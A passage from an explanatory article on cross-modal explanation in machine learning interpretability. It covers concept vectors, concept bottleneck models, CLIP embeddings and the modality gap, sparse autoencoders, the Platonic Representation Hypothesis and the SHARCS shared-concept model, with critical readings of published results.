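# Cross-modal explanation: explaining a prediction about one kind of data with concepts learned from another

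## What a cross-modal explanation is

A cross-modal explanation uses concepts from one kind of data to explain a model's prediction about another kind. It might explain a diagnosis from a heart trace in terms of what a heart scan would show, or the label a model gives a photograph in terms of words such as "striped".

In *SHARCS*, for example, Dominici, Magister and colleagues (2023) trained a model to add two handwritten digits, one given as an ordinary picture and the other as a graph. In the usual version of this format, described in *Graph-Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2022), the graph has 75 nodes, each representing a patch of similar colour in the original picture, and edges join nodes whose patches are adjacent. Neural networks can classify such graphs accurately. *SplineCNN* (2017), which introduced the type of network used for the graph half of the *SHARCS* model, reports 95.22%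 accuracy on single digits. A person given the same list of nodes and edges would struggle to say which digit it was.

Dominici and colleagues explain how the model interprets a graph by displaying the training pictures whose internal representations lie within a set distance of the graph's. If the pictures are all sevens, the model is treating the graph as a seven, so it makes sense that it answers eleven when asked to add the graph to a picture of a four. If the pictures are a mixture of ones and sevens, a wrong sum probably came from confusing the two digits.

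### Terms

A modality is a kind of input data, such as text, images, sound, graphs or gene expression. A photograph and its caption, for example, present the same scene in two modalities. In a cross-modal explanation, the concepts come from the source modality, and the prediction being explained is about data in the target modality. In the digit example, the pictures are the source and the graphs are the target.

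A concept is a property, such as "striped", that a person can recognise by name or from examples. Concepts can also be defined using data other than words or pictures. For example, *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) defines the concept "plasma cell" by the activity of marker genes such as MZB1, JCHAIN and SDC1.

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its activations. A concept vector is a direction in the space of activations that represents a concept. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) explain in *From Neural Activations to Concepts* how to find the vector for "stripes". One runs images with and without stripes through the network, fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations, and takes the direction perpendicular to the boundary. One can then shift the activations of a zebra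 picture slightly along that direction and see whether the probability of "zebra" goes up. The technique goes back to *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). Much of its appeal is that the examples can be chosen after training, so it works on a network that wasn't designed to represent stripes.

A concept bottleneck model is built to predict concepts first and then predict the label from those concepts alone, so it has the form f(g(x)). In the example from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), g scores an X-ray for concepts such as "bone spurs", and f uses those scores to grade the arthritis.

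A joint embedding is a space into which a model maps two modalities so that matching items lie close together. The best-known one is CLIP's, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. *Generative Models* (2026) gives the example of the phrase "a photo of a cat" and a real picture of a cat, which get very similar vectors in CLIP's space. For each batch of N pairs, training computes the similarity of every image to every text and raises the similarity of the N true matches relative to all the others. The model gets no other information about what the pictures contain. The closeness is only relative, since images and texts still occupy separate regions of the space (the modality gap).

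The last term is the sparse autoencoder. A single number in a network's activations often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Vilars and colleagues trained one for Virchow2, a model of stained tissue images. It has 20,480 features, and about 64 of them are active on an average patch of tissue.

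### Three parts and four kinds of link

A cross-modal explanation needs a source of concepts, a link between the two modalities, and a prediction to explain. Published work often supplies only the concepts and the link. Vilars and colleagues, for example, compare a tissue model's features with maps of gene activity and score how well they agree. Their result is useful for understanding what the model represents, but it doesn't explain any particular output, such as a diagnosis.

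The link does most of the work, and researchers have found it in four places.

- **Joint training on paired data.** The researchers train a model on records that describe the same thing twice, and penalise it when the two descriptions land far apart, as Dominici and colleagues did with digits.
- **An aligner into an existing joint embedding.** Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, took finished image models and fitted a linear map from each one's internal space into CLIP's, after which any phrase that CLIP can encode becomes comparable with the model's images.
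- **Features shared inside one large model.** Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, found a feature in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that is active on the eyes of a face typed in punctuation marks, on the lines of drawing code that produce an eye, and on prose about eyes in several languages.
- **Paired measurements of the same object.** Vilars and colleagues used tissue sections that a laboratory had both stained for the microscope and run through an instrument that records where each detected RNA transcript lies, so that every patch of the image comes with its own gene counts.

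Some of these links are stronger evidence than others. If training forces matching items together, finding them together afterwards is expected, as Dominici and colleagues acknowledge, and it reveals little about models trained in the ordinary way. An aligner can introduce meaning that the original model lacked, which is why Moayeri and colleagues restricted theirs to a linear map plus a constant shift. Shared features are more interesting as evidence because nobody trained the model to form them. The eye feature stretches the word "modality" somewhat, since the punctuation faces and the drawing code are all text, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) had already reported features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to images even though the sparse autoencoder learned them from text alone. Paired measurements have a different advantage because the gene counts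 come from outside the model, and in the work of Vilars and colleagues neither the image model nor the autoencoder was given them.

### Correspondence and reliance

"The model called this a zebra because of the stripes" contains two claims. The first, correspondence, is that something inside the model matches stripes. The second, reliance, is that the prediction would change if the stripes did. An explanation is faithful when it describes what the model relied on, so correspondence alone does not make it faithful.

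Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give an unusually clear case in which correspondence holds but reliance fails. It involves only images, but the lesson applies directly to cross-modal explanations. They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes, from one to ten, until it made no mistakes on training or test pictures. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and carries one vector per patch through its layers, plus a summary vector that it uses to produce the final answer. In the last layers, a simple linear readout applied to the vector of a single shape recovers the total count with over 90% accuracy. Huang and Chang then took two pictures, one with two shapes and one with only the first of them, and copied the last-layer vector of the shared shape from one run into the other. This did not change the model's answer, but copying the summary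 vector at the same depth did.

If an aligner had matched those last-layer shape vectors to the phrase "two objects", the match would be real, but it would not explain the model's answer, which no longer depended on those vectors. In the middle layers, by contrast, the readout recovers the count poorly, but copying a shape's vector from the two-shape picture changes the answer from one to two. A search for good matches would have missed these layers, even though they affected the answer. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the model is still moving information from the patches into the summary vector in the middle layers and has stopped by the last layer.

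*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) gives the general statement. Let O be the input, φ(O) the model's representation of it, M some property of the input, and f the classifier. There are cases in which a readout recovers M from φ(O) and yet, for every pair of values m₁ and m₂,

P(f(O) | do(M = m₁)) = P(f(O) | do(M = m₂)).

The "do" means that someone sets M to a value rather than just observing it. Such a case only requires a classifier that depends on some other quantity Z and ignores M, even though M is present in the representation. This existence proof shows that a successful readout of M is not enough to infer that the classifier relies on M, but it doesn't show how often that inference is wrong in practice.

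The remedy is to intervene on the information in question. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend removing or changing it and checking whether later stages of the computation change as expected. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, intervene across modalities by adding a direction found in text to a model's activations while the model generates an image. Such steering still leaves some doubt, because adding a direction may change the output in a way that the model's ordinary processing never does. Also, a feature that is active on a drawn smile may not help to draw it, and Tarng and colleagues got better results from steering features tied to the output than from steering features tied to the input.

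A concept bottleneck model computes the label only from concept scores, but this doesn't fully guarantee that the label depends on the concepts themselves. A score for "bone spurs" can also carry extra information about the label, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes how the final stage then relies on this leaked information instead of the concept.

### Captions and contribution scores

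An image caption also puts a picture into words, but it describes the input, so two classifiers that disagreed about a bird would get the same caption. *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues, 2023) describes a bird classifier with text that does depend on the prediction, because it picks out what distinguishes the predicted species from others. Even this text may justify the prediction well without accurately describing how the model reached it, so the paper distinguishes justifications from introspective explanations, which concern the model's internal logic. A cross-modal explanation in the full sense aims to be introspective.

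Other methods score how much each modality contributed to a prediction. DIME, a method covered in *A Survey on Interpretable Cross-modal Reasoning* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2023), separates each modality's individual contribution from the effect of their interaction. These methods don't use concepts from one modality to explain the other. For the digit sum, such a score could show that the graph mattered as much as the picture, but not that the model treated the graph as a seven.

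### Why anyone wants one

The most obvious reason to use a cross-modal explanation is that people can't read some kinds of data. A heat map over the digit graph would mark certain nodes as important without helping the viewer understand the prediction, whereas a row of handwritten sevens is easy to recognize.

A second reason is to save labeling work and expert time. The original way of training a concept bottleneck model requires concept labels for every image, and few datasets have them. Lee and colleagues describe the usual alternative, which is to take a list of concepts from elsewhere, such as 20,000 common English words or a language model's suggestions, and have CLIP score each image against each one. An aligner makes this possible for models other than CLIP, and once Moayeri and colleagues had fitted theirs, they could add a concept just by writing a phrase. They built a bottleneck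 classifier this way, with no concept labels in training, and it reached 93.8% accuracy. The concept scores were less accurate, with an AUROC of 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This calls for some caution, since a classifier can evidently get the label right from concept scores that track their concepts only fairly well. In pathology, where expert time is scarce, gene measurements let Vilars and colleagues check models against 52 kinds of cell without asking a pathologist to interpret features one at a time.

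Finally, the link may itself be a discovery. If a model trained only on stained tissue has a feature that follows the activity of certain genes, those genes may leave a visible trace that nobody had noticed. Hu and colleagues would call this a hypothesis about the tissue, because the model may have learned something other than the process that produced the data, and they ask for evidence from outside the model, such as new datasets or experiments. The gene data of Vilars and colleagues show how such a link could mislead. On their sections, a set of markers for mesothelial cells, which line the body's cavities, turned out to follow ovarian cancer, so they dropped it from the panel. If they had kept it, a feature that tracks a tumour could have been labelled a detector of healthy lining.

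## When two kinds of data can share a concept: theory and synthetic tests

When two concepts usually occur together, as with the mesothelial markers that turned out to follow a tumour, data from a second modality may not show which concept a feature stands for. Theory helps determine when paired data are enough to tell the two apart. Synthetic data help test methods because the researchers who made them know the right answer.

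### Where paired data come from

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, start from a simple account of how images and captions arise. Behind each scene is a list c of K numbers, one per concept, and nearly all of them are zero. A scene with a rabbit running through a forest has nonzero entries for "rabbit", "forest" and "running". Each modality d has its own generator g⁽ᵈ⁾, which turns the list into a picture, a caption or some other record:

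c ~ p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K,  x⁽ᵈ⁾ = g⁽ᵈ⁾(c).

The product means that the concepts are independent, so knowing that a scene contains a rabbit doesn't make a forest any more likely. The generators are smooth and locally invertible, so any small change in the concepts changes both the picture and the caption. Neither assumption is realistic, because rabbits and forests often appear together and most captions leave out most of what a picture shows.

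If an encoder such as CLIP's, followed by a sparse autoencoder, exactly reversed the generator, each feature would be one of the original concepts.

The data alone don't determine what the original concepts were, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. Suppose two concepts vary independently, each along a bell curve of the same width. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points. Rotating the axes by 30 degrees, or any other angle, leaves the cloud looking the same, and the two new coordinates again follow independent bell curves. A generator that first rotates the new coordinates back would produce the same pictures, so no amount of data would be enough to tell which pair was the original. The same argument extends to other smooth distributions, because a nonlinear generator can stretch each axis into a bell curve before the rotation and undo the stretch afterwards.

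Sparsity reduces the ambiguity somewhat, because a list that is mostly zeros usually doesn't stay that way when one rotates the axes, but in practice it doesn't remove it. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained five sparse autoencoders on the same embeddings from SigLIP2, a model similar to CLIP, changing only the random starting point. They matched the features of different runs one to one and found an average similarity of 0.16 across all features, but 0.92 for the 512 most heavily used, which account for about 99% of all activation. Common features, such as "red", are therefore fairly reproducible. Rare ones, such as a feature for yaks, may not reappear in the next run, so explanations that cite them deserve more suspicion.

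### What pairs add: cows and grass

We know that the picture and caption in a matched pair came from the same list c. This rules out turning the axes differently for pictures and captions, because the two lists recovered for a scene would then disagree. It doesn't rule out turning both the same way, so the features of the two modalities can agree with each other without matching the concepts a person would name.

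The difficulty gets worse when concepts occur together. Take 100 pairs of images and texts, invented for illustration:

| | "grass" in the text | no "grass" in the text |
|---|---|---|
| cow in the image | 48 | 2 |
| no cow in the image | 2 | 48 |

Suppose an image model has a feature that is active on exactly the 50 images with cows. Its correlation with the word "grass" is

(48 × 48 − 2 × 2) / (50 × 50) = 0.92.

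Someone looking for the word that best explains this feature could easily choose "grass", because "cow" and "grass" predict the same activation on 96 of the pairs. Only the 4 mismatched pairs, perhaps two cows in barns and two empty lawns, distinguish the concepts. Even those 4 are weak evidence, because a person captioning a cow in a field may not have mentioned the grass.

A million pairs of the same kind would contain 40,000 mismatches, enough for a method that specifically examines them. But the correlation would still be 0.92, so a method that only ranks words by correlation would score "grass" as highly as before. Collecting examples of cows on beaches would help more. If cows and grass always appeared together, no number of such pairs could separate them.

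### The Iso-Energy assumption

Dhimoïla and colleagues narrow the possibilities with an assumption about how strongly each modality uses a shared concept. They define a feature's energy as its average squared activation, and they assume that a concept which is really shared has the same energy in both modalities. If ψ(x)ₖ is the activation of feature k on input x, after the encoder and the autoencoder, the Iso-Energy assumption is

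E[ψ(x)ₖ² | x is an image] = E[ψ(x)ₖ² | x is a text].

A feature for badly cropped photographs need not satisfy this, since captions have no cropping. A feature for "blue" should.

Equal energy is a fairly weak requirement. A hybrid feature could have activation 1 on every image of a cow and on every text containing "grass", and 0 elsewhere. Its energy would be 0.5 in both modalities, so it would meet the requirement exactly, even though it represents different things in each.

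To apply the assumption, Dhimoïla and colleagues add a term to the autoencoder's training loss. For a batch of b matched pairs, let zᵢ(image) and zᵢ(text) be the two lists of feature activations for pair i, scaled to length one. The loss becomes

L = L_SAE − (β / b) · Σᵢ zᵢ(image) · zᵢ(text),

where L_SAE is the usual penalty for reconstructing the embeddings badly. The new term lowers the loss when an image and its caption activate the same features. This asks for more than equal energy. Identical activations on matched pairs imply equal energy, but a feature could have equal energy while being active on entirely different pairs. Success with this loss is therefore evidence for the value of matched pairs at least as much as for the Iso-Energy assumption itself. (SPARC and SCoCCA, two other methods, also use pairs to tie features together.)

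The new term does little to discourage the hybrid. A feature that tracked cows in both modalities would be active on both sides of 50 pairs if every caption mentioned its cow, and the hybrid is active on both sides of 48. The term has almost no effect when its weight β is below about 0.0001. Above 0.001, the autoencoder learns features that are active on every input, so any picture agrees with any caption.

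### The synthetic test

To test whether the added term recovers true concepts, Dhimoïla and colleagues built artificial embeddings from a known set of concept vectors, some belonging to one modality and others to both. The embeddings had similarity statistics close to CLIP's. The team trained an ordinary autoencoder and an "aligned" one, which has the added term, and gave both the correct number of concepts and the correct sparsity.

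They then found the best one-to-one pairing of learned features with true concepts and measured the cosine similarity between the activation patterns in each pair. The paper calls the average "matching accuracy", but a value of 0.52 doesn't mean the method found 52% of the concepts.

| | Ordinary autoencoder | Aligned autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Matching accuracy, assumption holds | 0.29 | 0.52 |
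| Matching accuracy, assumption fails | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Distance from true concept vectors, assumption holds | 0.396 | 0.184 |
| Distance from true concept vectors, assumption fails | 0.197 | 0.185 |

When the assumption holds, a shared concept has nearly the same direction in both modalities. The ordinary autoencoder learns separate features for each modality instead, while the aligned one gets much closer to the true vectors. When the assumption fails, each shared concept has noticeably different directions for images and texts. Both autoencoders then score roughly 0.82, so the extra term doesn't seem to create shared features where there are none.

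Every sparse autoencoder in the test reconstructed the embeddings almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.99, even the one with a matching accuracy of 0.29. This is perhaps the most useful result for anyone reading other work on sparse autoencoders, because it shows that good reconstruction is no evidence that the features are the right concepts.

The test is easier than real data in several ways. The artificial embeddings are linear combinations of concept vectors, whereas the theory allows nonlinear generators, and nobody knows the correct number of concepts for CLIP. Dhimoïla and colleagues vary how similar the directions and the paired embeddings are, but not how often two concepts occur together, so the test doesn't address the problem of cows and grass.

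### The modality gap

*Mind the Gap* (2022) was the first to describe the modality gap, in which CLIP's image embeddings lie in one narrow cone and its text embeddings in another. For embeddings of length one, Dhimoïla and colleagues measured large distances between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding: 0.72 for CLIP and 1.08 for SigLIP2.

The gap does little harm when CLIP searches for a caption. If one adds a fixed vector a to every text embedding, the similarity of a picture x to every text changes by the same amount, x · a, and the ranking of the texts stays as it was. For explanations it is more awkward. The difference between a text vector and an image vector may mostly reflect the fact that one is text and the other an image, and only partly what they are about. (Text and image activations also separate inside generative models.)

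Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap. *Mind the Gap* attributes it to the random starting point, which puts each encoder's outputs in its own narrow cone, and to a training process that preserves the separation, especially with mismatched pairs and a low temperature. Temperature is the setting that controls how sharply the training loss distinguishes similar items. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) simulated training without the factors that earlier work had blamed, and the gap remained. It attributes the gap to contrastive training itself, which pulls matches together and pushes everything else apart. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including too little training and captions that contain less information than their images, and notes that most of these explanations rest on experiments with few pairs.

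### Shared features or bridges?

When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on four vision–language models, they found the gap again at the level of features. Most features were active almost only on images or almost only on text, and this was truer still of the heavily used ones. Yet the models do match pictures with captions, so something has to connect the two sides. Papadimitriou and colleagues propose that features work in pairs, and measure the connection with a Bridge Score. For feature i on the image side and feature j on the text side, with directions dᵢ and dⱼ,

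Bᵢⱼ = E[zᵢ(image) · zⱼ(text)] × (dᵢ · dⱼ).

The first factor is high when the two features are often active on the same matched pair, and the second is high when their directions are similar. For instance, a visual feature for surfboards has strong bridges to a cluster of text features for related descriptions. The sum of Bᵢⱼ over all pairs of features is the average similarity between matched images and captions, as the autoencoder reconstructs them, so each score is one feature pair's contribution to that average.

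A bridge is still a correlation, so a strong one doesn't show that two features represent the same concept. In the invented data, an image feature for cows and a text feature for "grass" are active together on 48 of 100 pairs, compared with 25 for two unrelated features of the same frequency. If the cow and grass features also have similar directions, which CLIP's training encourages for things that appear together, they get a strong bridge even though neither is a translation of the other.

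Dhimoïla and colleagues disagree that bridges between one-modality features carry the alignment. They call a feature bimodal if between 5% and 95% of its energy comes from images. This definition is generous, but they report that most features sit near 0, 50 or 100%. They add up the Bridge Scores for pairs with at least one bimodal feature and divide by the total for pairs of one-modality features. A ratio ρ above 1 means that bimodal features carry most of the alignment. They trained both kinds of autoencoder on a million embeddings from each of six models, and measured how much worse the embeddings became at matching images to captions when the one-modality features were removed. The matching score is the share of items whose correct partner came first among 256 candidates.

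| Model | ρ, ordinary | ρ, aligned | Recall lost, ordinary | Recall lost, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.33 | 4.23 | 0.224 | 0.125 |
| CLIP-L | 1.57 | 4.09 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP | 4.07 | 16.02 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 8.74 | 16.58 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 0.007 | −0.006 |

The ratio ρ rises on all six models. It grows more than tenfold on CLIP and by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9 on the other five, although the paper describes the rise as more than tenfold across models. Some rise is expected, since the extra term trains the autoencoder to use the same features for an image and its caption.

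The recall figures are stronger evidence, because the added term doesn't directly train for them. On five of the six models, the aligned autoencoder's bimodal features alone match images to captions nearly as well as its full set of features. On CLIP, recall drops by more than 12 percentage points, so the paper's summary that removing the other features does no harm is too strong. Removing them also nearly closes the gap between the two modalities' averages, which falls from 0.72 to 0.04 on CLIP. Subtracting each modality's average gives slightly better recall, but leaves the two distributions of embeddings with different shapes. All these figures are for embeddings reconstructed by an autoencoder, not for the originals.

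Dhimoïla and colleagues also tried editing with the bimodal features. They added the embedding of a text describing a change, such as a different colour, to the embedding of a garment's photograph, then searched for the photograph that fits the description. Using only the bimodal part of the text embedding improved retrieval slightly on all six models. It also made the edited embeddings more like those of real images. On SigLIP2, a simple classifier could tell the ordinary edits from real images 99% of the time, but the restricted ones only 61% of the time. This suggests that the bimodal features carry content that is meaningful for both images and text.

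Part of the dispute may be about the autoencoders rather than the models. Papadimitriou and colleagues themselves point out that an autoencoder can make a neutral direction look like a one-modality feature. The type they used keeps only the strongest activations in each batch. If images score slightly higher than captions along some direction, only the image activations are kept, and the feature appears to respond to images alone. Dhimoïla and colleagues ran the same type of autoencoder on CLIP without their Iso-Energy term. With a small set of features, ρ was 0.97. With eight times as many features and more of them active at once, it was 2.71, marginally above the 2.69 of the aligned autoencoder at that size. So the size and type of the autoencoder can matter as much as the Iso-Energy term. The term also didn't make the features more reproducible. On CLIP, it increased the average distance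 between dictionaries from different random starts from 0.15 to 0.22.

The case for shared features therefore looks fairly good for most of these models, though less clear-cut than the paper suggests, and it doesn't show that the bridges aren't real. The difference matters a good deal for explanations, because a shared feature named from text can keep that name on images, subject to the usual checks. A bridge only links two different features that have similar directions and tend to appear together, so the name belongs to one feature and is being borrowed for the other.

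### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

So far, the two encoders have learned from each other through paired data. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the much bolder claim that pairs aren't necessary. They hypothesize that neural networks trained separately, on different data and even different modalities, converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable. The name refers to Plato's cave, with images and texts as shadows of the same world.

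Huh and colleagues tested it with 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each item, an image model lists the ten most similar images and a language model lists the ten most similar captions. The score is the average overlap between the lists. Better language models had more overlap with image models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 by chance. They leave open whether 0.16 indicates poor agreement or strong agreement with some noise.

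They also give a mathematical argument for why convergence might happen. Imagine a world of discrete events z, in which every modality records each event exactly, so that different events always give different records. A network learns from one modality by telling records that occur close together in time from records that don't. Under mild conditions, the best embedding f for this task satisfies

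f(x₁) · f(x₂) = log [ P(x₁, x₂) / (P(x₁) P(x₂)) ] + constant,

so two records have similar embeddings when they occur together more often than chance. Because each record corresponds to exactly one event, the probabilities are the same for the pictures as for the captions. The two networks therefore end up with the same similarities, up to a constant, even though neither has seen the other's data. As a partial check, Huh and colleagues built a map of colours from how often they occur together in images, and another from language. Both roughly matched human perception of colour.

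The argument depends on one-to-one recording, which real modalities don't provide. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", a sentence that would be hard to convey in a photograph. They suggest that the information two modalities share limits how closely their representations can agree.

### How much of the convergence is real

Part of the original evidence was a statistical artefact. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger models score higher without being more alike. Wider networks produce longer embeddings, and many similarity measures give long embeddings a positive score even when they contain random numbers. Deeper networks have more layers, and since researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers, it is more likely that some pair will match well by chance. To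 correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers, and count only the similarity that exceeds what the shuffled data produce.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. With a common measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities, the correlation between a language model's capability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when agreement was measured by the overlap of nearest neighbours. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall layout or the exact distances. They say this "refines rather than refutes" the original hypothesis.

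In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that image and language models agree in any detail even on which items are neighbours. Among only 1,024 items, the ten nearest are about 1% of the collection, and an item may count as a neighbour only because nothing closer is available. When they let the models choose from 15 million items, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same modality kept an overlap of 0.35 or more in the same test, so the test itself doesn't explain the drop. For a photograph of a car, an image model might pick another car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Longer captions increased the overlap, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. Newer language models didn't continue the upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Agreement on broad categories remained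 stable.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, dispute the conclusion of Gröger and colleagues. They argue that the earlier comparison mixed up whether a measure looks at near or distant items with whether it compares which items are related or how far apart they are. For a global measure that ignores distances, they connect all items in each model's space with the shortest possible network of links and count the links that two models share. This agreement also grows with model size. When distances must also match to within about 1%, only about 6% of the agreement remains, both for neighbours and for the network.

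Their distinction between relations and distances is convincing, but the network is less global than it sounds. The shortest network always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are nearest-neighbour links, and the 0.97 correlation between the two measures is unsurprising. You and colleagues also use the same 1,024 items, so the objection about coarse neighbourhoods applies to their result too. Overall, the evidence supports agreement between vision and language models about what broad kinds of things go together, but not a shared representation in any finer sense.

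### What convergence would and would not license

If the strong form of the hypothesis were true, two models would have the same similarities between all items, so their points would have the same arrangement and one space would be a rotated copy of the other. An aligner like the one Moayeri and colleagues fitted between image models and CLIP would then have a good theoretical basis, and a simple map would be the right kind to look for. Huh and colleagues suggest that one could even find such maps without paired data.

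Even if the two models converged, they might not share concepts that a person can name. Rotating a space leaves all similarities unchanged, so agreement about similarities doesn't determine which direction means "striped" or "cow", the same ambiguity as in the round cloud of points. Convergence also wouldn't separate cows from grass. In the argument of Huh and colleagues, similarity depends on what occurs together, so both models would put cows near grass, and each would appear to confirm the other. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical version of this objection, arguing that similar internal structure is not enough to show that two models represent the same thing, and that the hypothesis risks mistaking a spurious correlation for a representation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that agreement depends on the test data as well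 as the models, and that there is no consensus on what the models would be converging to.

Whether a classifier relies on a shared concept has to be shown separately. Even if two models had identical representations, a classifier built on one of them could ignore most of what the representation contains, as Huang and Chang's shape counter does.

The evidence supports a weaker form of the claim, in which a text concept is a reasonable guide to broad categories in an image model, such as animals or vehicles, but a poor guide to finer distinctions, such as a car's pose. There is less support for other modalities. Koepke and colleagues found that better language models agreed only slightly more with a video model, and no more with an audio model. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that do well on many tasks, and accept that a specialised system may rely on shortcuts. A network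 trained only to detect one condition in heart traces is specialised in this way, so explaining it with concepts from heart scans requires traces and scans from the same patients.

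## Models trained on paired data to share concepts

Researchers can train a model on records that describe the same thing in two modalities, so that it uses one set of concepts for both. The link between the modalities is then part of the model, and researchers don't have to look for one afterwards. It is less clear what the link shows, because a model trained to make the two descriptions agree may learn concepts that a person wouldn't recognise.

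### How SHARCS builds a shared space

Dominici and colleagues build their shared space in two steps. Each modality i has a local concept encoder gᵢ, which turns an input xᵢ into k numbers between 0 and 1. The encoder is a network suited to the modality, such as a convolutional network for images, followed by a rescaling step and a sigmoid, which maps any number into that range. The rescaling compares each input with the others in its training batch, so a concept is strongly active only on inputs that stand out.

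A shared concept encoder hᵢ, which is another small network, then maps the k local concepts to t shared ones. The last part, f, predicts the label from the shared concepts of all the modalities and receives nothing else:

cᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ),  sᵢ = hᵢ(cᵢ),  ŷ = f(s₁, …, sₙ).

So far, nothing makes the third number in a picture's list mean the same as the third number in a graph's list. The loss takes care of that:

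L = T(y, ŷ) + (λ / |M|) · Σ ‖sᵢ − s_q‖.

T is the usual penalty for a wrong answer. The sum runs over a set M of pairs of modalities, and each term is the distance between two descriptions of the same thing. Dominici and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and compute the distances on a random tenth of the data at each training step. Computing these distances for the digit-sum task requires every digit to exist both as a picture and as a graph, even though each addition uses one picture and one graph.

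The explanations by near neighbours use distances between these shared concepts. Suppose there are only two of them, and the image of a six is at (0.9, 0.1). The graph of a six is at (0.85, 0.2) and the graph of a four is at (0.2, 0.8). The distances from the image are

√(0.05² + 0.1²) = 0.11 for the graph of the six,
√(0.7² + 0.7²) = 0.99 for the graph of the four.

With a cut-off of 0.3, the method retrieves the six and leaves out the four.

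Dominici and colleagues don't label the shared concepts, but on the digit tasks they first train each encoder to recognize its own digit. The sevens therefore form a cluster partly because both encoders were already trained to recognize sevens. On the other tasks, the encoders are trained only on the final answers and the pairs.

### What the SHARCS tests measure

The four tasks are artificial, and three of them are designed so that one modality isn't enough.

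- **Logic.** One input is a table of six bits, of which two matter, and the other is one of four kinds of graph, each standing for two bits. The answer is yes if the two bits differ in both the table and the graph.
- **Digit sum.** The model adds a digit shown as a picture to one shown as a graph.
- **Half digits.** The model names a single digit from one half given as a picture and the other half given as a graph. The better of the two halves alone already gives about 93%.
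- **Caption match.** The model decides whether a caption correctly describes a picture of one object. The pictures are in the style of CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes with simple shapes.

The most informative comparison is with a model that has local concepts but no shared space.

| Task | Accuracy, SHARCS | Accuracy, no shared space | Completeness, SHARCS | Completeness, no shared space |
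|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 98.7% | 99.0% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Digit sum | 89.6% | 88.2% | 83.1% | 57.0% |
| Half digits | 94.0% | 93.9% | 85.0% | 71.5% |
| Caption match | 90.2% | 90.1% | 78.5% | 60.0% |

Sharing the concepts barely reduces accuracy. The completeness score measures how much of the task one can solve from a simplified form of the concepts. To compute it, Dominici and colleagues group the concept scores into clusters, give a decision tree only each input's cluster number, and check how often the tree predicts the right label. On the digit-sum task, the tree does nearly as well as the full model, so the clusters contain most of the information needed for the task. A high score doesn't mean that a person could say what any cluster stands for.

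The SHARCS paper also tests the model with one modality missing, but supplies the same content in the other modality, for example two pictures instead of a picture and a graph. The model finds the training graph whose shared concepts are closest to those of the extra picture and uses that graph's concepts. On the digit sum, accuracy is 98.0% when a picture replaces the graph and 82.5% when a graph replaces the picture, going by the order in which the appendix lists the encoders. Without the shared space, the figures are 13.7% and 10.8%. On caption match, SHARCS gets about 93% either way, while the other models do no better than guessing. SHARCS scores lower than another model only on half digits with the second modality missing, where it gets 55.1% and a model that describes each input by its distances to a fixed set of examples gets 60.1%.

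The 98.0% is higher than the 89.6% the model reaches with both modalities, which Dominici and colleagues attribute to a less noisy concept space. A simpler explanation may be that pictures are easier to classify than graphs, so replacing a graph with a picture removes the harder half of the problem. The result is still good evidence that the two sets of concepts are interchangeable for this task, because a retrieved graph of the wrong digit would usually produce the wrong sum.

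### A shared space without nameable concepts

Dominici and colleagues also use the CLEVR-style objects to test whether the shared space contains properties that people have names for. They take an object in one modality, retrieve its match in the other, and check whether the two have the same shape, size, material and colour. The data have 3 shapes, 2 sizes, 2 materials and 8 colours, so if these occur equally often, a random match would agree on 36.5% of the attributes on average.

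| Attribute | Chance | Two rival models | SHARCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 33.3% | 30–33% | 51–57% |
| Size | 50% | 45–51% | 62–64% |
| Material | 50% | 49–52% | 53–54% |
| Colour | 12.5% | 11–16% | 28–30% |
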